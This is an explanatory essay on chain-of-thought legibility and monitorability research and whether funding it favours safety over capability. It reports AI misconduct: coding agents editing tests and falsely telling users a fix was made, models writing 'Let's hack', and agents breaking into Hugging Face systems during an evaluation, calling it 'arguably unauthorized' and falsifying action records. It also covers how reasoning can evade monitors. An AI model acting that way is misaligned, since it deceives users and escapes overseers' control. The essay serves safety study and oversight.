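# Chain-of-thought legibility research: does it advance safety more than capability?

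## Legible reasoning and how research on it can favour safety or capability

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer or an action. At first, users got ordinary models to write one by asking them to reason step by step. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Most of that text is in ordinary language, so a person or a second model can read it and sometimes find a plan to cheat or do damage. Legibility research tries to keep the text readable, accurate about what drives the model's behaviour, and useful for catching misbehaviour.

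Research on legible reasoning can serve both safety and product development. A reasoning trace that lets a monitor catch an agent cheating can also show an engineer where the agent went wrong, and AI companies have uses for both. Anyone funding this research from a safety budget therefore has to ask whether it adds more to safety than to capability, and how much of either gain would have happened without their money.

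### Why long problems end up in writing

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, each working on the output of the one before. After the last layer, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software samples one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Each pass through the layers is called a forward pass. A forward pass can do a huge amount of arithmetic in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence.

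Each layer in a later pass can use intermediate results from earlier positions, but only those from lower layers. A result computed near the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only through the token the model writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from several rival laboratories and outside groups, therefore describes the text as working memory. On a problem with enough dependent steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

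In long multiplication, for example, one works out 347 × 286 on paper by writing 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082, then adding them to get 99,242. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on such problems in two ways. The model was nearly perfect when it wrote out the intermediate steps, but when it had to give the product directly, it began to struggle at three digits by three and failed completely on larger numbers.

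Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, supports the same conclusion. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) analyses transformers, the standard architecture of language models, with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. A transformer of this kind that must answer at once can solve only problems in a narrow class called AC⁰, roughly those that very shallow circuits can handle. Given T written steps, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but considerably more if it grows in proportion to the input. These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not establish which tasks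 a particular commercial model can manage without written steps.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the longest computation a system can do between one readable point and the next. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, mark the tokens as readable, and count the operations along the longest path that avoids them. Adding up n numbers counts as only log₂ n operations, since a circuit can add pairs in parallel. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, each at its maximum text length, the upper bound is 4,490 operations at one billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion. The bound is therefore about 2.6 times as high for a model 27 times as large. Doubling the text length adds only 20 operations to the larger model's bound.

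A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so its hidden depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the standard design's depth grows only with the logarithm of that number. A model could also skip words altogether by feeding its final hidden state back in as the next "thought". Such multi-step reasoning in a model's internal numbers, with no text to read, is called latent reasoning.

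The depth argument shows that something must pass through the text, but not that anyone can understand it. Readability comes mainly from pre-training, in which a model learns the ordinary meanings of words by predicting human writing. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a version of the depth measure that counts a token as a readable stopping point only if its meaning goes back to pre-training. The reinforcement learning that follows typically rewards only the final answer, not the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out an advantage of this, which is that the chain of thought may contain an intention to misbehave that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. However, the reward also does not require the reasoning to be in good English.

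Tokens can also help a model without expressing any reasoning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), suitably trained transformers did better on certain problems when they could produce rows of dots before the answer. Those problems split into parts that a model can work on in parallel, and the dots gave it more room to do so. The argument from working memory therefore supports monitoring only where the steps are serial and the task exceeds the model's no-CoT capability, meaning what it can do without writing any reasoning. That capability is growing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded".

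### One cheating agent, four properties

A coding agent told to repair a program until a test passes may instead edit the test and leave the program broken. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes models that have done this.

Legibility is how easily a person or another model can follow the written reasoning. The reasoning is legible if the agent writes that the repair is hard and that it will change the expected value in the test, but not if it expresses this in clipped fragments and oddly used words. Davies and Bearman propose a score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), which a language model would assign after being calibrated against human ratings. The score would not measure whether the reasoning is correct or whether it reflects the computation of the model that wrote it.

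Faithfulness is how accurately the written reasoning reflects what caused the answer. Suppose the agent writes that the test contains an outdated value that needs correcting, when it actually edited the test because the repair was difficult. That sentence is legible but unfaithful. Davies and Bearman separate three ways this can happen. The model may write a justification for an answer it has already settled on; it may use the text as room to compute without describing the computation; or it may hide content in innocent-looking wording, which is steganography. Experiments have found misleading reasoning in current models, so legibility alone is weak grounds for trust.

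Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given behaviour, such as cheating, from what it is shown. Guan, Wang and colleagues stress in *Monitoring Monitorability* that this depends on both the monitor and the model being monitored. A faithful account in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. Their score multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags 90 of 100 cheating runs and clears 95 of 100 honest ones scores 0.855. One that flags everything scores zero, and random guessing scores 0.25. One of their tests gives an agent an impossible coding task, so a pass proves tampering. In one run, the agent wrote in its chain of thought that overriding the clock was "arguably cheating". In another, its chain of thought contained no hint of wrongdoing, and it told the user that it had implemented the fix.

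A monitor can succeed even when the trace is unfaithful. The excuse about an outdated value still reveals that the agent touched the test, and an alert monitor will look there. A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three OpenAI models some code, another model's security analysis with its reasoning, and a reference answer. Across three open-weight models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It accepted one claim that embedded null characters would make a program overflow its memory, although all the functions involved stop at the same null character. In a companion test, a monitor correctly picked out answers that a hint had changed, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well,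 so the test did not show that the trace helped.

The cheating example is limited evidence because editing a test takes little thought. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to reason in writing and merely having a propensity to do so. An agent that spells out a simple cheat shows a propensity, which further training could remove. Lengthy sabotage that requires planning might force the model to write out its reasoning. Much of the everyday success of monitoring could depend on propensity, the less reliable of the two, and Korbak and colleagues say they do not know how much depends on each.

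CoT controllability is how well a model can shape its chain of thought on instruction, and a high value is a warning sign for monitoring. If an agent can follow an instruction never to mention the test file in its reasoning and still cheat competently, the monitor loses its best evidence. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* uses harmless instructions as a proxy, such as writing only in lower-case letters or avoiding certain keywords, across more than 13,000 tasks. The 13 reasoning models it covers were poor at this, and no frontier model complied in more than 15.4% of its traces. Those figures are already dated, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

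### Five kinds of project under one label

Legibility research covers at least five kinds of project: measuring monitorability, preserving it through choices of training and architecture, training models to be more monitorable, analysing reasoning traces, and making reasoning readable for users. These projects have quite different effects, which a single verdict on legibility research would obscure.

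Measurement requires cases in which the experimenter knows the truth. Guan and colleagues create such cases in three ways. They change something in the input and ask whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour shifted; they set problems with only a few possible routes to a correct answer and ask whether the route is visible; or they build situations, like the impossible coding task, where the outcome reveals the behaviour. Outside the laboratories, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, pursues the same goal in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), with the aim of detecting sabotage. Measurement does not change the model, so its safety value depends on someone acting on the result.

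Preserving legible reasoning depends largely on what developers refrain from doing, but also on model architecture. OpenAI has committed not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models, because penalising bad thoughts may teach a model to stop writing them down. DiffusionGemma produces text by repeated refinement instead of strictly one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its hidden serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding standard Gemma model if the intermediate drafts are unreadable, and at 1.1 times if they are readable. Because the result depends almost entirely on whether the drafts are judged readable, Sheffield and colleagues want criteria that developers can apply before training begins. Redwood Research, the safety organisation behind their paper, has also proposed that outside evaluators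 verify reports of hidden depth across companies' most capable models, including internal ones.

The monitorability tax is whatever capability, speed or money a developer gives up to keep a model monitorable. Guan and colleagues describe one version, in which the developer runs a smaller model for longer so that it roughly matches a larger one and is easier to monitor, but pays more for computing.

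Some projects train models to be more monitorable, whereas preservation projects avoid intervening. The usual training tool is process supervision, which rewards or penalises the reasoning steps. It might make a model reason more safely, but it might also teach the model to write what graders like to read. In that case, an excuse like the cheating agent's, about an outdated value, would be a product of the training. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves open whether process supervision may prove right even if it degrades monitorability. The two kinds of project can therefore conflict, and a funder who backs both is making opposite bets on whether process supervision helps. Guan and colleagues tried a method that needs no retraining. They asked the model follow-up questions and passed the new reasoning to the monitor,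 which improved detection in many of their test settings.

Trace analysis means reading a model's reasoning, without trying to change it, to find out what happened. Korbak and colleagues list several uses, including finding early signs of bad goals and discovering that a model had detected it was being tested. Traces also reveal faulty evaluations, where a bug or a memorised answer explains the score. Safety and capability are hardest to separate in this kind of research, because a developer who learns from a trace that a coding agent misread an error message can use that to build a better agent.

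Work on readability for users is the closest to product design. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw trace, the provider's summary of it, and the explanation shown on screen. Each step away from the raw trace can lose information that a monitor needs. A summary may omit the hesitation and backtracking that would have shown the agent considering cheating, and make the reasoning look tidier than what the model wrote. Users may well prefer the summary, in which case their satisfaction is poor evidence of a safety gain.

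Chain-of-thought legibility research draws on similar skills and budgets to two neighbouring fields, interpretability and control. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Control research designs safeguards meant to prevent harm even if the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Legibility research overlaps with control because monitors that read chains of thought are one of the tools used in control.

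### Counting safety gains against capability gains

The idea that the order of inventions matters more than their number predates reasoning models. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that a technology with large commercial potential probably cannot be stopped, but that people can influence how fast and in what order technologies arrive. He called the resulting policy differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Under this policy, for example, vaccines should advance faster than biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology should be in place before many powers can attack with it. Advances that help attack and defence equally count as neutral, with some exceptions. Deciding which technologies to slow and which to speed up can be contentious. Bostrom's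 own list of technologies to promote included superintelligence, because he thought it would help with other risks.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, restated the idea for research funders and regulators. They recommend considering whether to delay technologies that increase risk and to advance three kinds that reduce it: defensive technologies, safety technologies and lower-risk substitutes. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes safety technologies as ones that modify another technology to reduce its harm, as carbon capture does for a power station. If legibility research fits any of the three categories, it is a safety technology. It is more a body of methods than a device, but when Sandbrink and colleagues announced the preprint of *Differential technology development*, they saw merit in a broad definition of technology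 that includes methods. Their approach also requires that someone can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing, which they find is only sometimes possible.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) asks researchers to report how their work affects both general capabilities and safety, and to improve the balance between the two. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that people often label research as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Research counts as differential safety work only if it advances safety more than dangerous capability. A capabilities spillover is a gain in general capability that results from work done for safety.

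Neither paper's comparison, as stated, includes what other people would have done anyway. The following rule adds it. It is a home-made illustration with invented numbers, useful for seeing which disagreements matter:

value = (1 − p)·S − k·(1 − r)·C

S is the project's safety gain and C is its capability spillover. Others would have produced a share p of the safety gain and a share r of the capability spillover anyway. The counterfactual shares, which would not have happened without the project, are therefore 1 − p and 1 − r. k is the harm done by one unit of capability, measured in units of safety.

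Let S = 10, C = 4 and k = 1. If nobody else would have produced any of the project's results, the project is worth 10 − 4 = 6. The other cases differ only in what others would have produced without it.

| p | r | Safety gain credited | Capability harm charged | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 | −1.2 |

The same research could fit either the first row or the last. In the first, it might be a test for hidden cheating that no company planned to build, while other work was about to produce the same lessons for training better agents. In the last, companies already had the safety result, and the project's main effect was to release a useful training trick early.

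The middle row is relevant to the objection that companies will pay for legibility research anyway. Outside funding reduces both the benefit and the harm attributable to a project. When p and r are equal, the rule simplifies to (1 − p)·(S − k·C), so outside funding moves the value towards zero without changing its sign. Neglectedness, which is how little money and labour a problem already receives for its size, is thus a guide to how much a project can matter in either direction. Outside funding can make a good project harmful only if it covers the safety gain more fully than the capability gain.

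The same standard applies to defenders of the research. If they excuse the spillover because the capability was coming anyway, they must also ask whether the safety result was coming anyway. Without the research, these results would usually have come later, so p and r depend on how much a delay would matter. A monitoring method that arrives a year early is worth a great deal if developers deploy dangerous agents during that year, but much less otherwise.

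Whether a project is a net loss then depends largely on k, the units of harm done by each unit of capability. The project is a net loss if k exceeds 10 in the first row, 2.5 in the middle row, or 0.625 in the last. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a legibility project and still disagree about funding it, because one fears faster AI progress more than the other does.

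## The case that legibility research is safety work

In 2022, two years before the first commercial reasoning models, the researcher Tamera Lanham proposed using written reasoning to oversee language models. Models had recently begun to do much better at logic and mathematics when prompted to work step by step. Lanham wanted to have a model write out its reasoning and then check that reasoning before anyone acted on the answer. An overseer who sees only answers may be unable to tell an honest model from one that behaves well to win trust, but the reasoning might show the difference.

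For this to work, researchers would need tests of whether the written reasoning leads to the answer, models that pass those tests, and tools for judging the reasoning. A test could corrupt a crucial step in the chain of thought. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on that step. To build models that depend on what they write, Lanham suggested using fewer layers, which leaves less room for hidden steps. Another idea was to train the model against an adversary that tries to predict the answer from the model's internal state halfway through the reasoning. If the adversary succeeds, the model may not need the rest of the text, so training would discourage this.

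An automated overseer could then block an action and raise an alarm if it flagged the reasoning behind it. Developers could also train the model on human approval of its reasoning, but Lanham warned that this might teach the model to hide reasoning people dislike.

Critics objected that an AI system could cause a disaster without planning one. People have driven many species to extinction by clearing forests or spreading pesticides, without intending to harm the animals. An AI system pursuing a large project could harm people in the same way, and its reasoning would contain no hostile plan for an overseer to find. Lanham accepted this limit. The proposal targeted reasoning that people would disapprove of, such as plans to deceive them or gain power, and Lanham expected other dangers to remain even if it succeeded.

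### Why supporters expect harmful plans to appear in the text

By 2025, companies were selling models that reasoned at length in writing. The companies had built these models to solve harder problems, and easier oversight was a side effect. Korbak calls this luck in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the 2025 position paper. Ten years earlier, researchers had expected AI agents to come from neural networks that reasoned entirely in long lists of numbers. People could have supervised the behaviour of such agents but not seen their goals or plans.

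In the position paper, Korbak and colleagues argue that the most serious misbehaviour would probably take more planning than a model can do without writing. Examples include sabotaging a research project over several weeks and secretly copying a model out of a company's computers. Monitoring readable reasoning would then work best on the most serious misbehaviour, even if it missed many smaller offences.

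Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the claim has limits. A model might write down the harmless part of a plan and work out the incriminating part internally. Some dangerous actions also need little reasoning, and there will be more of them as people trust AI systems with important tasks. For example, an agent that controls a company's payments could do serious damage with a single command.

Critics often cite experiments in which a model's chain of thought leaves out what caused its answer. Korbak thinks people make too much of these results, because many of the experiments use questions that the model could answer without writing anything, so the text can be a mere performance. Korbak points to research by METR and Google DeepMind suggesting that faithfulness rises with difficulty. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad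 that the model uses for memory and planning, and suggests that most safety analyses may not need it to record every step. These arguments offer little reassurance about the growing number of tasks that models can do without a chain of thought.

Models also write out their intentions when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" while exploiting flaws in a task or manipulating data. Models could stop doing this if they learned that someone was reading.

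### What could make reasoning unreadable, and what developers could do

Korbak and colleagues describe several ways models could lose this openness. Earlier language models learned almost entirely from text that people had written or graded. Reinforcement learning on outcomes weakens the tie to human language, so reasoning may drift away from readable English as companies spend more computing power on this training. Models could also lose openness through process supervision, even if it aims only to make reasoning shorter or less offensive, or through architectures built for latent reasoning.

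Training can also affect a model's reasoning even when nobody grades that reasoning. The same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers may make its reasoning more agreeable too. If human raters can see the reasoning, it may also influence the scores they give the answer.

Even careful use of a monitor can have this effect. Suppose a developer uses one to find cheating during training and fixes every task that allowed the cheating it found. Over several training runs, the developer removes the kinds of cheating that the monitor detects and leaves the kinds it misses. A fall in detected cheating could then mean that the models cheat less, or that the remaining cheating is harder to detect.

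The position paper therefore recommends that developers create standard evaluations of monitorability and publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the documents that companies release with new models. It also recommends that they consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For example, if monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer that chose an architecture without readable reasoning would record and explain the decision.

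Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether companies should show chains of thought to users. Showing them could let users report problems, but it would also give companies a reason to train the reasoning to look harmless, to avoid embarrassment or legal trouble.

Some of these requests have since become more concrete. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report on their evaluations to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose enough about their architectures for outside scientists to judge whether copies of a model could communicate with each other without readable text.

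### How the benefits could favour safety

These claims support an argument that legibility research advances safety more than capability. Companies got readable reasoning as a by-product of training for capability, and they can make further progress without it. Reinforcement learning needs only a correct answer to reward, and some architectures can reason without text. Ordinary competition could therefore make reasoning unreadable, which gives safety researchers a reason to work on preserving it for oversight.

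Research that protects chain-of-thought legibility need not make models more capable. Testing whether a model's chain of thought can be monitored does not change the model's weights. Declining to train on the chain of thought does not improve the model either, and the developer gives up a training signal that might have been useful. If this work helps people catch misbehaviour and adds almost nothing to capability, it mostly benefits oversight.

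The rule from the previous section shows why this would matter to a funder. When p and r are equal, a project does more good than harm as long as k, the harm per unit of capability, is below S/C. A hypothetical measurement project with a safety gain (S) of 10 and a capability spillover (C) of 0.5 is worthwhile as long as a unit of capability does less than 20 times as much harm as a unit of safety does good, so people who disagree sharply about the dangers of faster AI progress could all support it.

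The premise that capability can grow without readable reasoning is a forecast. If readable reasoning turns out to help models solve problems, companies will have their own reasons to keep it, and outside researchers will have less to protect.

The safety gain also depends on whether companies act on the results. A charity can pay for a test showing that a training method makes reasoning less honest, but it cannot make a company stop using it.

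### What overseers have learned from reading the reasoning

In an early comparison from March 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker, a senior author on the position paper, prompted less capable language models to monitor a stronger one. Monitors that could read the stronger model's chain of thought were better at catching misbehaviour than monitors that saw only its actions. The study also supported the case for restraint. Korbak recounts that using a chain-of-thought monitor to provide rewards during training made the model's reasoning less monitorable.

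The study is now old for this field, and its models were much weaker than today's. Later work pointed the same way, at least for a time. METR (2025) used simple chain-of-thought monitoring to find and catalogue reward hacking in its own evaluations. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. METR concluded that the models knew users did not want them to cheat and did it anyway. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) described monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, though OpenAI has since reported lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra.

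The largest practical test so far followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to its records, and they worked at its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent to one another and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, that include the raw chains of thought.

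The chains of thought were especially useful for working out motives. A record of actions can show that an agent entered a system it should have left alone, but often not why. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

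Such details affect the remedy. Clearer instructions might have been enough if the agents had misunderstood the limits of their task, but an agent that recognises a limit and then justifies ignoring it needs different training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes reasoning of the second kind, in which an agent called the activity "arguably unauthorized" and then continued because it might lead to a solution. Other agents refused to take part and wrote that what they had seen was unethical.

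Gizmodo later reported Greenblatt's view that not having chains of thought "would have greatly undermined our investigation". The chains of thought were also more trustworthy than some of the other evidence. Agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions, but Ajeya Cotra, another investigator, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the agents had not tampered with their chains of thought.

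The investigation does not show how much the chains of thought helped on their own, because the agents' messages to one another were also in natural language. Even with both sources, the investigators could not always tell what a passage of reasoning meant, and there was too much material for three people to read. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to catch, and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

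Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, thinks such incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than better AI can make up for it. Natural-language reasoning helped make this case easier, and Greenblatt doubts that future investigators can count on it. Funders therefore have a reason to pay for better ways to read and check large numbers of traces, as well as for keeping each trace readable.

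In its own review of the incident, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Before the incident, OpenAI had used chain-of-thought monitors on many of its largest training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations in which the incident began. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

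The estimate probably overstates the monitors' performance somewhat, because OpenAI had improved them during its review using what it had learned about the behaviour they were meant to catch. OpenAI also found that a separate automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, so reading the reasoning may not have been the only way to detect them.

Detection alone might not have been enough either. One OpenAI team had noticed some of the warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were. The incident is good evidence that chains of thought help people reconstruct what happened, but weaker evidence that monitoring them would have prevented the harm.

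### Training models to reason more clearly

The argument that legibility research advances safety more than capability is much stronger for measurement and restraint than for training models to reason more clearly, because such training changes the model. A model that learns to set out its steps in order and state its assumptions might also make fewer mistakes. If so, other developers could adopt the method for that reason alone.

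Lanham's proposal already had this difficulty. Lanham wanted models with trustworthy reasoning to be reasonably competitive with ordinary ones, so that they could serve as a safe alternative. Achieving that would mean finding a way to build capable models as well as safer ones. Suppose a training project has the same safety gain of 10 as the measurement project but a capability spillover of 8. It becomes harmful once k exceeds 1.25, compared with 20 for the measurement project. Someone only slightly more worried about faster AI progress than hopeful about the safety gain would reject it.

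The safety gain from such training is also less certain. Rewarding clear reasoning is a form of process supervision, so it might produce tidy explanations that reveal less about what the model is doing. In that case the training would reduce safety, even if faster progress posed no danger. However, Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some supervision of reasoning could make models substantially better behaved. They warn that promising to preserve chains of thought in their present form no matter what could rule out useful methods, and they recommend monitoring only as an addition to other safety research.

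Korbak's claim therefore covers only part of legibility research. Most interventions in this area involve complicated trade-offs, in Korbak's view, but developing measures of monitorability and using them in training and deployment decisions seem to have no significant downside. This position is reasonable, but both activities carry some risk. Korbak and colleagues recommend testing how well models reason without writing anything down. Safety researchers need such tests to know when monitoring will fail, but a company that wants to build models with hidden reasoning could use them to track its progress. If a company's release decisions come to depend on monitorability scores, its developers will also be tempted to train for a good score, which could bring back the pressure on the reasoning that restraint is supposed to avoid.

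## The case that it also makes AI more capable

Critics of legibility research expect it to make models more capable, whatever researchers intend. They think even measuring legibility has this effect, because companies can use what safety researchers learn about reasoning traces to train better models, run them more cheaply and sell them more widely.

### Finding failures and repairing rewards

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, which for a coding agent can include editing the tests it is supposed to pass. A developer who spots this in the chain of thought can close the loophole, and the agent then has to fix the program to earn its reward. Closing the loophole makes the agent both cheat less and program better, so the developer can't separate the safety gain from the capability gain.

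*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a model for putting its reasoning between special tags, partly to make later analysis easier. Its researchers noticed new habits in the text, such as a sudden increase in the word "wait" when the model began to reconsider its work. They also found that training for too long on scores from a model of human preferences could lead to reward hacking, so they used those scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. A monitor that caught such hacking as it began might have let them use the scores for longer. But DeepSeek doesn't estimate how much reading the traces improved its models, so the paper is better evidence that developers want readable reasoning than that it makes models much more capable.

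Tests of faithfulness can also reveal ways to run models at lower cost. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to find out when the model had settled on an answer. On some tasks, the model settled on its answer well before the text gave any sign of it, and the rest of the reasoning contributed little. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the text for monitoring, but a company can use the same probes to save money by stopping the model once a probe is confident of the answer. On one set of general-knowledge questions, this saved many tokens with little loss of accuracy. A project like this might have considerably more capability spillover than the 0.5 assumed for the hypothetical measurement project in the previous section.

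### Traces as training data

Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, its reasoning model. One, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 47.0%. If safety researchers persuade a company to publish its raw traces so that outsiders can check them, its competitors therefore also get valuable training data. Some companies hide their traces to prevent copying.

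The evidence is mostly against the idea that clearer traces make better training data, which would be one way for legibility research to make AI more capable. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on R1's raw traces, on summaries of them, on explanations written afterwards, and on correct traces generated by a simple algorithm. Training on the raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. The researchers also asked 25 people to rate whether they could follow every step of each kind of trace without confusion. The raw traces scored 3.46 out of 5 and the algorithm's traces scored 4.84, yet the algorithm's traces were among the worst for training. The experiment covered only questions about which events overlapped in time, and no model had more than about 8 billion parameters.

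A trace may be useful for training because it suits the model that learns from it. *TraceForge* (2026) reports that rewriting a strong teacher's reasoning in the style of the student's own model family improved results by 3.7 and 7.1 points over the teacher's original traces, with the same questions and answers. A style familiar to the student is not necessarily clear to people. In medicine, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes distilled models whose answers improved while their written reasoning got worse. The same study warns that developers often reuse such traces to train further models, so the errors in them may eventually cause harm.

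Distillation on reasoning traces also takes more computing. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scale or Reason?* that the traces are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary training answers, so a developer could instead use the same computing to train a larger model on ordinary answers. When they held computing constant, ordinary answers were at or near the best choice in most of their comparisons. Traces reached that level only on open-ended tasks, with models of at least 7 billion parameters. The main spillover here therefore comes from publishing traces at all, and making them easier for people to read probably adds little.

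### Checking steps

A method for finding the first bad step in a chain of thought can help a monitor detect misconduct, and it can also help a model choose between solutions. Process supervision is the precedent. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained one checker on 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions, and another only on whether the final answers were right. Each chose from 1,860 solutions per problem, all written by a version of GPT-4. The step checker picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the answer checker and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented this as good for alignment, because the method rewards reasoning that people endorse. It also claimed a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics,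 meaning that the safer method also performed better. OpenAI released the 800,000 labels publicly. But DeepSeek tried process rewards and dropped them because, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts, it was hard to define a step in general reasoning, judge whether one was correct, and stop the model from exploiting flaws in the checker. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, still use step-level rewards to improve reasoning, though they observe that most reinforcement learning now relies on outcomes. Process supervision did improve capability, but within two years the simpler method of rewarding outcomes had produced much larger gains.

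### Making agents safe enough to sell

Monitoring can increase the use of AI without improving any model. A bank might give an agent access to its payment system only if a monitor could read the agent's reasoning and stop a suspicious transfer. The developer would then gain revenue for training its next model and experience of how agents fail at real work.

This spillover into wider deployment grows as the research succeeds, and it could outweigh the safety gain. Suppose a monitor halves the rate of serious incidents per task, and companies respond by giving agents three times as many tasks. The number of incidents then rises by half. This could happen wherever distrust limits the use of agents. The same risk applies to other safeguards that customers trust, so it is a reason to be careful about any safety work that widens deployment, rather than a special objection to legibility research.

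### The Visible Thoughts Project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation, considered these spillovers before reasoning models existed. In November 2021 it offered $1.2 million in prizes and funding for a dataset of written-out thoughts (MIRI, 2021). Writers would produce text adventures, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. They would also record the dungeon master's thinking at each step. In one sample, the dungeon master notes that a character recognises the voice of someone shouting but doesn't know that the person is fighting a zombie.

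MIRI offered $20,000 each for the first ten stories, and $1 million to anyone who could organise a hundred more. Each story would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, most of them thoughts. MIRI planned to train a language model to write such thoughts before each passage. Researchers could then see whether the thoughts helped them predict the story, and whether editing the thoughts changed the story.

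The announcement's hypothesis was that such training could make models easier to understand, "and perhaps also more capable, though this is not the goal". Nate Soares of MIRI thought it plausible that the stories would have more coherent plots and fewer contradictions. He added that the technique might work beyond stories, and would need to in order to help align more powerful systems. A larger safety gain would therefore probably have come with a larger gain in capability.

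MIRI's policy was to try such projects privately first, and to go ahead only if the benefits for alignment outweighed the likely gain in capability. It had tried this one privately in mid-2021, but the work went too slowly. Soares also favored going public because other people were already publishing related results and the likely capability gain was modest. In terms of the earlier rule, Soares was arguing that r was high and C was low.

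Soares was right that written thoughts could make models more capable, but MIRI's project contributed little to that. MIRI stopped recruiting writers in October 2023 and closed the project in May 2024, a few months before companies began selling reasoning models. Those models did not need a library of human thoughts. DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, learned to reason at length from rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, with no worked examples at that stage.

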